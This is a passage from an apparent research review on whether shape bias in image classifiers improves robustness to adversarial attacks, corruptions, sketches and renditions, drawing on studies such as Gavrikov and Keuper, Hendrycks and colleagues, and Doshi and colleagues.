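The three edge classifiers on Fashion MNIST all had to work from outlines, yet their accuracy after a 40-step attack ranged from 0.2% to 76.8%. Relying on edges therefore gives no protection by itself. The classifiers differed in how easily a small change in the image could alter the edge map. Robust Canny blurs the image and discards weak brightness changes, which probably removes much of what the attack adds. A filter like this might protect a network even if the information it keeps doesn't describe shape.

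The protection is still real. On ImageNet, an edge classifier scored 22.7% at the standard attack budget, while an ordinary network scored zero. Sun and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients, and the edge classifiers withstood it better than adversarially trained networks did. That makes gradient masking a less likely explanation of their results.

Edges worked best on images with clear outlines, such as clothing and faces. Robust Canny loses too much information on more cluttered photographs, so the team added edges from a small learned detector. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 67.9% to 79.2% but lowered accuracy under the 40-step attack from 36.3% to 33.1%, compared with 44.2% for adversarial training. On ImageNet, too, the edge classifier was more accurate than the adversarially trained network after one attack step but less accurate after 40. The edge classifier's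 accuracy was still falling between 10 and 40 steps, while the adversarially trained network's had almost levelled off, so a longer attack might widen the gap.

In *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on edge maps of medical images, including brain scans with and without tumours. They report that these classifiers withstood attack better than ones trained on the original images, but they used only a single-step attack, a weaker test that also made Sun and colleagues' learned edges look fairly robust.

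Kihara and colleagues note that they did not try AutoAttack or perturbations larger than 1/255. The gains from Lu and colleagues' visual diet also come from tests with very small perturbations.

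## Does shape bias help with sketches, cartoons and other renditions?

Shape bias should help most with drawings, because they keep an object's outline but not its natural texture. Networks that learn to use shape recognise more drawings than ordinary networks, but some texture-biased networks recognise just as many as the shape-trained ones. The largest gains have come from training on web images, which include millions of drawings.

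Most of the evidence comes from the 50,000 sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R, and the 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. Hendrycks and colleagues limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes partly to avoid classes that are hard to tell apart in renditions, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two datasets aren't independent.

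### Sketches: the share kept and the number right

Gavrikov and Keuper tested their 48 ResNet-50 networks on both ImageNet sets. The table shows seven of them in order of shape bias, with accuracy in percent. Retained accuracy is for sketches only.

| Network | Shape bias | Clean | Sketches | Retained accuracy | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (timm B1K) | 0.19 | 79.2 | 31.2 | 0.39 | 43.0 |
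| Baseline | 0.21 | 76.2 | 24.1 | 0.32 | 36.2 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 0.35 | 74.6 | 29.7 | 0.40 | 41.6 |
| Noise training | 0.51 | 67.2 | 20.0 | 0.30 | 36.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 32.6 | 0.43 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 3 | 0.65 | 62.8 | 20.9 | 0.33 | 37.0 |
| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 0.50 | 40.2 |

The network trained only on stylized images kept half of its clean accuracy on sketches, the largest share of all 48 networks. It was also 6 points more accurate than the baseline on sketches, although it was 16 points worse on photographs. Low clean accuracy can make the retained share look high, but that can't fully explain this result, because the adversarially trained network had similar clean accuracy and kept only a third of it.

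Absolute accuracy gives less support to the idea that shape bias helps. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was the most accurate of all 48 on both sketches and renditions, yet its shape bias was well below that of the stylized-only network. The timm B1K network was slightly more accurate than the stylized-only network on sketches, although it was more texture-biased than the baseline. Some of its advantage comes from being a better classifier overall, but it also kept more of its clean accuracy than the baseline did. It scored 43% on stylized photographs, compared with 37% for the baseline, so it may have become better at using shape without coming to prefer it.

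The method used to raise shape bias seems to matter more than the amount. As with corrupted photographs, the noise-trained network did much worse than the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its accuracy on sketches was 12.6 points lower and fell below the baseline.

Li and colleagues' label experiment is more direct evidence for using shape, because shape labels led to higher accuracy on sketches than texture labels did. But that difference is only about half the gap between the timm B1K network and the baseline.

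Stylized photographs are also renditions, but they aren't a fair test of stylized training, because the test images look like the training images. They make up a third of the average in Gavrikov and Keuper's concepts group. The stylized-only network leads the DeepAugment and AugMix network on that average, 53.7% to 45.6%, but trails it 35.1% to 39.7% when the stylized photographs are excluded.

### What stylized training did for ImageNet-R

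When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, they used it to compare several ways of making a ResNet-50 more robust. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The ordinary photographs come from the same 200 classes as the renditions.

| Change to the ResNet-50 | Error on photographs (%) | Error on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise in training | 8.1 | 62.1 |
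| Stylized training | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 |

Stylized training lowered the error on renditions by 5.4 points but raised the error on photographs by one point. AugMix did nearly as well on renditions and also lowered the error on photographs. A larger network with ordinary training lowered the error on renditions by 5.2 points, almost as much as stylized training. Adversarial training, which greatly raises shape bias, raised the error on renditions. The gap between its two error rates is the smallest in the table, but only because its error on photographs was so high.

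Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that varied augmentation helps with renditions by moving networks away from natural textures, and took this as support for the idea that texture bias harms robustness. Part of their reasoning is circular. They suggest that larger networks and varied augmentation reduce texture bias because both improved the scores, but this assumes that texture bias harms robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements do confirm that augmentation reduces texture bias. Shape bias was 0.21 for the baseline, 0.30 with AugMix and 0.39 with DeepAugment.

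Tests in which the texture stays much the same give better evidence that texture is involved. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to classify businesses from photographs of shop fronts in North America, then tested them on shop fronts in France. Stylized training raised the error there from 56.7% to 59.3%. In another test, clothes appeared at new sizes, from new viewpoints or partly hidden, and no method helped much more than expected from its results on ordinary test images. Stylized training therefore seems to help when an object's surface changes, as the shape argument implies, but not with every unfamiliar image.

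### Training on some kinds of picture and testing on another

Researchers who study domain generalization test how well a network handles a kind of picture that was missing from its training. With PACS, they usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, train it further on three of the dataset's four kinds of picture and test it on the fourth, so a network tested on sketches has already seen paintings and cartoons. Several methods for this task are designed to make networks depend less on texture.

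Wang and colleagues discourage a network from recognising objects by small patches. They attach a side classifier that sees one location at a time in the output of an early layer and tries to predict the class from it. The main network learns to classify the whole image correctly while making the side classifier fail:

training loss = main loss − λ × (average side loss over all locations)

λ sets the penalty's strength. If the main loss is 0.4, the side loss is 1.2 and λ is 1, the total is −0.8. With the seven classes of PACS, a side classifier that can only guess has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95, which lowers the total to −1.55. Training therefore pushes the early layer to remove class information from single patches, so later layers have to combine information from across the image. Because the side classifier keeps learning too, a superficial change in the early layer isn't enough to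 defeat it.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, vary the style inside the network instead. Like Mummadi and colleagues, they change the average and spread of each feature map, but they take the new values partly from another training image:

new average = α × (own average) + (1 − α) × (other image's average)

The number α is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the spread is mixed in the same way as the average. If a map's own average is 3, the other image's is 1 and α is 0.25, the new average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. A second classifier is trained to identify the object from style alone, and the early layers are trained to make it fail.

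A third approach gives the network shape information directly. *The Role of Shape for Domain Generalization on Sparsely-Textured Images* (Honarvar Nazari and Kovashka, 2022) combines an ordinary ResNet-18 with two branches, one given only an edge map and the other an approximate skeleton of the object. A skeleton is the set of centres of the largest circles that fit inside an outline, so a horse's leg becomes a line down its middle. The paper approximates the skeleton with ring-shaped filters, which respond strongly where a ring touches the outline in more than one place.

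The table shows accuracy on PACS in percent, before and after each change. Each column names the kind of picture left out of training.

| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on local prediction (AlexNet) | 63.3 → 66.9 | 63.1 → 67.1 | 54.0 → 62.6 | 87.7 → 88.6 | 67.0 → 71.3 |
| Style variation (ResNet-18) | 78.1 → 83.6 | 75.1 → 77.7 | 68.4 → 76.3 | 95.4 → 95.5 | 79.3 → 83.3 |
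| Edge and skeleton branches (ResNet-18) | 71.6 → 69.1 | 70.3 → 71.2 | 61.8 → 71.2 | 95.1 → 92.2 | 74.7 → 75.9 |

All three methods helped most on sketches, by 8 to 9 points, and either barely improved accuracy on photographs or lowered it. We would expect this if the methods shift a network from relying on texture to relying on shape. The scores are comparable only within a row, because small details of training affect them a lot. Honarvar Nazari and Kovashka note that published baselines for the same architecture range from 65.3% to 71.5%, a spread larger than most of the average gains in the table.

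The gain on sketches might come from learning to ignore colour rather than from shape bias, but one experiment makes this less likely. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility because sketches are the only colourless pictures in PACS. When Honarvar Nazari and Kovashka added greyscale conversion to the training of their ordinary network, its accuracy on sketches barely changed, going from 61.8% to 61.2%.

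In their other comparisons, ordinary augmentation produced most of the improvement. Combining greyscale conversion with colour changes, cropping, flipping, noise and an edge filter raised the ordinary network's average accuracy from 74.7% to 81.6%. Adding the edge and skeleton branches as well raised it only to 82.5%. On sketches, the augmentations added 12 points and the branches another 4.6. The branches also make the network larger, which may account for some of their benefit.

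Honarvar Nazari and Kovashka argue that the most helpful augmentations are those that reduce texture bias. Noise and colour changes gave the highest averages of any single augmentation. But flipping images left to right, which has no obvious effect on texture bias, raised the average more than the edge filter did (77.0% against 76.5%).

The edge branch, using outlines alone, beat the ordinary network on sketches, 69.8% to 61.8%, but lost by 19 points on paintings and 25 on photographs. On DomainNet, which is larger and has 345 classes, combining the skeleton branch with the ordinary network raised accuracy on sketches from 34.0% to 35.6% but made almost no difference on quick doodles (10.3% to 10.4%), even though these are very sparse drawings. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) also reports that edge maps help most when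 the new kind of picture lacks texture.

The gains can be smaller on a larger test. On ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues' method raised AlexNet's accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.1%. It corrected 1,617 of AlexNet's errors but introduced 1,098 new ones. Some of the new errors seem to come from relying on overall shape, such as mistaking a keyboard with missing keys for a crossword puzzle.

Methods that alter the training images did better. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports 17.6% accuracy on sketches for an AlexNet trained on stylized images and 18.1% for one trained on images passed through random filters, which disturb colour and fine texture. Random filtering doesn't use paintings, so the benefit of stylized training for sketches doesn't seem to depend on artistic style.

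Of the three PACS methods, Nam and colleagues' shows most clearly how shape bias relates to accuracy. They trained similar networks on photographs from 16 ImageNet categories and found that shape bias kept rising as they strengthened the penalty on style. Accuracy on PACS peaked at a moderate penalty and then fell. They suggest that a strong penalty makes training harder, in which case shape bias would not be directly causing the fall. Shi and colleagues found a similar peak with Informative Dropout.

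Nam and colleagues also tested the harder case of training on only one kind of picture. After training on the PACS photographs alone, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 29.1% on sketches and 23.6% on cartoons, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven classes. Their method raised these scores a lot, to 40.7% and 35.1%, but the network still misclassified most of the drawings.

### Networks that have already seen drawings

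Much larger gains come from much larger training sets. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network first trained on about a billion Instagram images and their hashtags. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. First training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with ten times as many labelled images barely helped, lowering its error from 63.9% to 62.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the images' content explained the difference, because ImageNet's collectors excluded drawings and Instagram has many.

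Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this suspicion with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match web images with their captions. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images. They labelled 19,000 by hand, then trained classifiers to separate natural images, which keep fine texture, from renditions, which have flat or simplified texture. After discarding uncertain cases, they had 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The renditions alone outnumber ImageNet's training images by about twelve to one.

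They then trained networks with the same architecture on sets of 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained. The table gives average accuracy in percent on test sets from which the team had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
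| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Removing renditions from training cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, although the network saw just as many images and did slightly better on natural ones. CLIP's success with drawings therefore depends heavily on having seen drawings in training. The original test sets understate this effect because several, including ImageNet-R, contain at least 5% natural images. On those original sets, the network trained only on natural images scored 22.0%.

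Training on natural images helps a network recognize renditions. The more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions the network needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, networks trained without renditions stayed at roughly 40% of the accuracy of those trained on a random web sample. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, though the largest web collections contain billions of images.

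Sketches are often familiar to current web-trained models. Models like CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of each class. The descriptions that *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists for ImageNet cover sketches, doodles, paintings, tattoos, embroidery and origami as well as photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for many of the same forms when they built ImageNet-R. Someone who needs a classifier for drawings can train it on drawings without worrying about shape bias.

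Recognising drawings is still difficult for networks trained only on photographs. Kihara and colleagues' 2026 network misclassified more than 70% of ImageNet-Sketch images, even with its event-camera teacher.

Exposure to drawings and reliance on shape may also be hard to separate. Drawings have little natural texture, so training on millions of them could teach a network to use shape. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, models trained on images paired with text had a much stronger shape bias than similar models without such training. Measuring shape bias in CLIP networks trained with and without renditions would show whether the drawings cause that difference.

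## Would a better measure of shape use change the verdict?

Shape bias may predict robustness poorly because shape matters little, or because cue-conflict images are a bad test of how networks use shape. Researchers have built several new tests to address the second possibility. Scores on two of them correlate with robustness to damaged images at 0.81 and 0.95, more strongly than shape bias does. Both tests measure how well a network recognises objects, while shape bias measures which cue it prefers. These results make it more plausible that recognising shape well helps with damaged images, but they don't show that raising shape bias does.

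### Texture over the whole picture

Style transfer covers both the object and the background of a cue-conflict image with texture, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. When *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded out the background texture, every model's shape bias rose. One ResNet-50, trained without labels, reached nearly 100%.

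Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, also found large increases in scores when they masked the background for 86 networks. Masking raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training raised scores on the original images, so changing the test images can affect scores about as much as changing the network.

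The cues in cue-conflict images are also hard to see. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture in each image, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The team also found that, across classes, networks' accuracy on the shapes in these images correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. The standard test may therefore measure the use of fine contours more than the use of an object's overall form.

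### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* measures how much accuracy a network keeps when one cue in an ordinary photograph is weakened, instead of using images with conflicting cues. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut the photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall form but leaves parts such as an ear or a wheel mostly whole, while a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photograph to grey.

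Twenty people took the same test on 800 photographs in 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose from a list of category names. In the original cue-conflict experiment, people chose from icons, which show an object's outline and may have made them rely more on shape. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

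| Observer | Shape, 3 × 3 shuffle | Shape, 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when a 6 × 6 shuffle broke up the objects' parts. The team concluded that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. The shuffle also affected people more than the other changes did, though far less than it affected the ordinary network. CLIP's results were the closest to the human pattern.

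The comparison between cues is not quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. By the team's measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so we would expect shuffling to do more harm. Shuffling also adds straight seams. When the team drew the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.54, compared with 0.07 on shuffled photographs. The seams alone may therefore account for about half of its loss at that grid size. The finding that networks depend heavily on local shape seems sound, but the claim that they have no texture bias is less secure.

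The balance between shape, texture and colour also changes with the subject. The team trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Disrupting shape harmed performance most on everyday photographs. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Those for aerial or satellite images depended more on texture, probably because fields and residential areas look like patterns from above. A measure of shape use that predicts robustness on ImageNet might therefore be a poor predictor of a satellite classifier's robustness.

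The study did not test networks on standard corruptions or attacks. But each of the four columns in its table measures a kind of retained accuracy, and the modern recipe improved all four. Recipes like this leave a ResNet-50's shape bias at about 0.2. A network can therefore keep more of its accuracy when it loses either shape or texture cues without changing which it prefers.

### Scoring shape and texture separately

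Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace cue conflict. It shows a network one cue at a time and has 6,000 source photographs in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. The team isolated shape by turning each object into white contours on black, and texture by rearranging patches cut from inside it. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

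A network's score depends on how high it ranks the correct class among all the ImageNet classes:

shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

If a network ranks the correct class 1st, 2nd and 100th on three images, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. The team calculated texture sensitivity the same way on the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

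On cue-conflict images, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks showed a significant rise in shape preference, while three networks trained with methods designed to teach shape did not. On the new benchmark's images, the results were reversed. Kim and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that cue conflict is unreliable, since adversarial training isn't meant to teach shape.

That argument is partly circular, because its standard for a good test is whether the results match what researchers expected. One of the three shape-trained networks was also the fine-tuned network from the 2018 experiments, which had already lost its extra shape bias. The new shape images consist of thin contours, so the test could miss a real gain in the use of coarse form. Adversarial training improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes, for example, but hardly changed it on edge drawings. The results also depend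 on the choice of categories. With less distinctive categories, adversarial training did have a significant effect on preference, and the shape-teaching methods did not.

Kim and colleagues compared their scores only with clean accuracy. But Gavrikov and Keuper tested many of the same networks on ImageNet-C, so the two sets of results can be compared. In the table, the first three columns of numbers come from Kim and colleagues and the last comes from Gavrikov and Keuper.

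| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Retained accuracy, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Modern recipe (A3) | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| AugMix | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
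| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Shape sensitivity fits these results better than shape bias does. The adversarially trained networks have the highest shape bias, but they neither recognise contours better nor retain more accuracy than the ordinary network. AugMix, mixed stylized training and the torchvision V2 recipe all raised both shape sensitivity and retained accuracy. The A3 recipe is a clear exception, with high shape sensitivity but no gain in robustness. The training methods also differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that recognising shape caused the gains.

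### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that classifiers can't solve using texture. Each pair of pictures contains the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf, for example, in one order and an elephant in another. To make a pair, they used an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually removes it, guided by a written description. At each step, the generator made a prediction for each arrangement, and they combined the two predictions so that the same pieces would form both animals.

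A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

The test has 72 pairs of pictures and nine possible animals. A network must classify both pictures in a pair correctly, so guessing scores about 1/81, or 1.2%. A network that used only the pieces and not their order would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero. Suppressing texture can't raise this score by itself, though it can raise a network's measured shape bias.

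The BagNets, which use only small patches, scored between 1% and 6%, so detecting the seams between pieces helps little. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17% and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs 24%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, scored 78%, although the two transformers had similar clean accuracy. The score of another high-scoring transformer, DINOv2, fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with their neighbours, but barely changed when they could exchange it only with distant patches. These checks are good evidence that the score measures how a network combines the parts of an object.

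Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably, but neither had much effect on the configural score. Across all 86 models, the two measures correlated at 0.64.

The configural score was also the better predictor of robustness to noise. Doshi and colleagues tested the models on images from ten classes with five types of noise at several strengths. The correlation with noise robustness was 0.81 for the configural score and 0.62 for shape bias, a statistically significant difference. (They used a version of shape bias adjusted for how accurately a model recognises shape, so 0.62 isn't the correlation for the standard score.)

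Because the two measures overlap, it is useful to ask how much shape bias predicts among models with the same configural score. The partial correlation estimates this:

(0.62 − 0.81 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.81²) × (1 − 0.64²)) ≈ 0.23

The same calculation for the configural score, holding shape bias constant, gives about 0.69. So once we know how well a model combines the parts of an object, its shape bias adds little information about how it handles noise.

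This is the strongest correlational evidence that shape matters, but the comparison mixes convolutional networks with transformers, and networks trained on ImageNet with others trained on hundreds of times more images. DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, all trained on very large collections, had the highest configural scores. A large and varied training set could improve both the configural score and robustness to noise, even if neither affected the other. Models trained on web images may also have an advantage on the anagrams, because the team asked the generator for a "high-quality painting" of each animal and these models have seen far more paintings than those trained only on ImageNet. A correlation among models trained on the same images would be more convincing, but Doshi and colleagues don't report one.

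Stylized training gives another reason for caution. It makes networks more robust to noise, as the 2018 experiments showed, but hardly changes their configural score, so at least that improvement must come from something other than greater use of configural shape.

### Objects hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues' test, which uses images where a scene forms the outline of an object, supports the same conclusion. The network trained on stylized images identified only 14.3% of the hidden shapes despite its strong shape bias, and its internal representations grouped the images mostly by scene.

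Networks trained on the developmental visual diet did better, but shape bias alone does not explain the improvement. The version that favours accuracy has a much stronger shape bias than an ordinary network, yet it identified only 16.4% of the hidden shapes, compared with 36.2% for the version that favours shape.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a high cue-conflict score does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape. The stylized network handles noise well but finds few hidden shapes, so a network can resist noise without being good at combining distant parts of a picture.

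### Recognising an object from either cue

The highest correlation with robustness comes from a measure that counts texture as much as shape. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, made two versions of each photograph. For the shape version, they repeatedly spread colour along edges but as little as possible across them, which leaves smooth regions with clear boundaries. For the texture version, they scattered 32 points over the photograph and divided it into cells by assigning each part to its nearest point. They then filled each cell with a piece from a random place in the same photograph, which preserves textures such as fur but breaks up the animal's shape.

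Neither version needs style transfer, and no texture from another class competes with the shape. The team combined a network's accuracy on both versions into one score:

cue-decomposition robustness = (shape accuracy + texture accuracy) / (2 × original accuracy)

A ResNet-101 scored 32.6% on the shape versions, 84.8% on the texture versions and 98.9% on the originals. Its cue-decomposition robustness is therefore (0.326 + 0.848) / (2 × 0.989), or 0.59. The team also divided each of these accuracies by its average over all the models, then used the results to calculate a new shape bias.

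They tested 43 classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on images with text. They measured how much accuracy each classifier retained, averaged over changes in contrast, removal of coarse detail, removal of fine detail, random noise, and a distortion that shifts the wave patterns in an image. The table gives rank correlations with this average.

| Measure | Rank correlation with retained accuracy |
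|---|---|
| Cue-decomposition robustness (shape and texture) | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on shape versions alone | 0.89 |
| Shape bias from cue-conflict images | 0.79 |
| New shape bias | 0.71 |

The new measure of preference predicts robustness less well than the old one. Measuring ability instead of preference improved the prediction, and adding texture improved it further. FLAVA, a model trained on images with text, shows how little preference can matter. It has the highest shape bias on the new measure in the paper's main table, 0.65, and the ResNet-101 has one of the lowest, 0.36, but both retained 67% of their accuracy.

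A correlation of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because the score itself measures robustness. It measures how much accuracy a model keeps when images are smoothed or scrambled, so we would expect it to predict how much the model keeps under five other alterations. One of those five, the removal of fine detail, also resembles smoothing. The score would be useful for choosing a robust model, but it doesn't show why the model is robust.

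The value of 0.79 for ordinary shape bias is also much higher than any that Gavrikov and Keuper found across their full set of ResNet-50 networks. The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference. Heinert and colleagues compared different architectures, from the old VGG-19 to recent transformers, and newer models tend to be better on many measures at once. Their main table also leaves out adversarially trained networks, which reversed the correlation in the ResNet-50 set.

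The ranking of measures changes for semantic segmentation. Across 23 segmentation models, the combined score had a rank correlation with robustness of at most 0.57. The correlation was higher for accuracy on the shape versions alone (0.76 on street scenes and 0.85 on a more varied set of photographs) and for the new shape bias (0.81 and 0.75). Shape may matter more in segmentation because the network has to find the boundaries of objects. However, transformers were more shape-biased and more robust among these models, so architecture may account for much of the link.

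### Is the disagreement mostly about method?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, argues that much of the conflict in this literature comes from flawed tests. Cue-conflict images put texture in the background, and tests that suppress a cue leave some of it behind. The published version, *Position*, adds that researchers often mistake sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. This would explain why teams disagree about whether networks rely on shape or texture.

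Kayyam compared the two approaches on very simple images. Squares always had a striped texture and circles a dotted one, so a network could learn the task from either cue. Kayyam then swapped the textures (conflict) or removed one cue (suppression). Networks relied more on texture than on shape in both tests, which suggests that the two approaches needn't give opposite answers when the images are clean.

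Kayyam goes further and argues that texture bias is built into convolutional networks and will last until researchers change the architecture. The experiment gives only limited support for this. A simple network without convolution and a transformer also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. We also can't infer much from 28-pixel squares and circles about what a network could learn from a million photographs. The experiment did not measure robustness to corruption or attack, so it can't show whether the architectures Kayyam recommends would be more robust.

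### Which earlier conclusions survive

The new measures strengthen the case that stylized training helps mainly by making the training images more varied. It helped with noisy photographs but brought little or no improvement on the anagrams and only a small one on hidden shapes. But the mixed network became better at recognising contours, so shape may still have contributed.

The conclusion about adversarial training also holds. Much of the rise in shape bias comes from weaker use of texture, since adversarially trained networks show no general gain in recognising shape on either the anagrams or the contour images. These networks resist attack far better than ordinary ones, so their resistance doesn't seem to depend on the abilities the new tests measure. The papers that introduce the new measures don't report how shape use correlates with accuracy under attack, so the earlier evidence on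 attacks still stands.

It looks less certain that using shape lowers clean accuracy. Among ResNet-50 networks, clean accuracy fell as shape bias rose, but Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose with both shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity. The earlier drop may have come less from using shape than from training methods that reduce the use of texture.

Recognising shape better may still make a network more robust to corruption. Li and colleagues' experiment with shape and texture labels remains the best direct evidence for this. Testing the networks from that experiment on the anagrams would show whether shape labels teach a network to combine the parts of an object or only to recognise its contours.

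## Should robust machine vision copy human visual biases?

Copying human visual biases doesn't look like a reliable way to make a classifier robust. People recognise objects mainly by shape and cope well with damaged images, but some classifiers have passed human accuracy on altered images with much less shape bias than people have, and others with a nearly human shape bias do little better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Copying human biases may still make a classifier's mistakes easier to anticipate.

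### The case for copying people, and the case against

Human vision is the best working example of robust recognition, and shape may be part of the reason. The attack that made a ResNet-50 mistake bananas for a crocodile doesn't fool people. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change that small could, and they attribute this to people's heavy reliance on shape.

A classifier that makes the same kinds of mistakes as people would also be easier to supervise. Most people can tell which photographs are hard to make out, so they would know when to double-check its answers. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) argues that more human-like models would be more predictable and less prone to shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that happens to work on the training images, such as the grass in most photographs of cows.

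The main objection is that human robustness may come from something other than shape bias. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test in which networks had to classify familiar objects seen from viewpoints chosen to confuse them. Most networks' accuracy fell from 70–80% on standard photographs to below 20%, though people easily recognise the published examples. An odd viewpoint changes an object's outline but leaves much of its texture visible, so a preference for outlines would not obviously help, and people must have some further ability.

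Shape bias may also be a by-product of whatever makes people robust. Hermann and colleagues concluded that training images affect texture bias more than architecture or training objective does. The image changes that reduced texture bias most resembled variation that human eyes and surroundings produce naturally, such as blur and shifts in colour. Varied experience might therefore give people both a shape bias and robustness, without one causing the other.

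### Fifty-two models on altered images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. Five of the 17 test sets contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized photographs and cue-conflict images. The other 12 contained photographs altered by changes such as noise, blur, lower contrast or rotation. The viewing time and number of categories were the same as in the original cue-conflict experiment.

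The table shows six of the models. Error consistency measures how far a model errs on the same images as people.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, a large transformer | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
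| ResNet-50, adversarial training code with a budget of 0 | 1.3 million | 54.5 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L2 budget 5 | 1.3 million | 50.1 | 0.240 |

Noisy Student and ViT-L beat the human average on these images without a human-level shape bias, so a model doesn't need one to match people here. ViT-L's shape bias was 0.42, compared with 0.96 for people. A Noisy Student network in Oliveira and colleagues' pool scored above 0.6, which is high for a classifier but still well below the human score.

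Training on more images had the largest effect on accuracy. Part of that effect may come from familiarity, since a collection of 400 million web images probably includes many grey or low-contrast ones. People in the comparison also saw each image only briefly, and they might have done better with more time.

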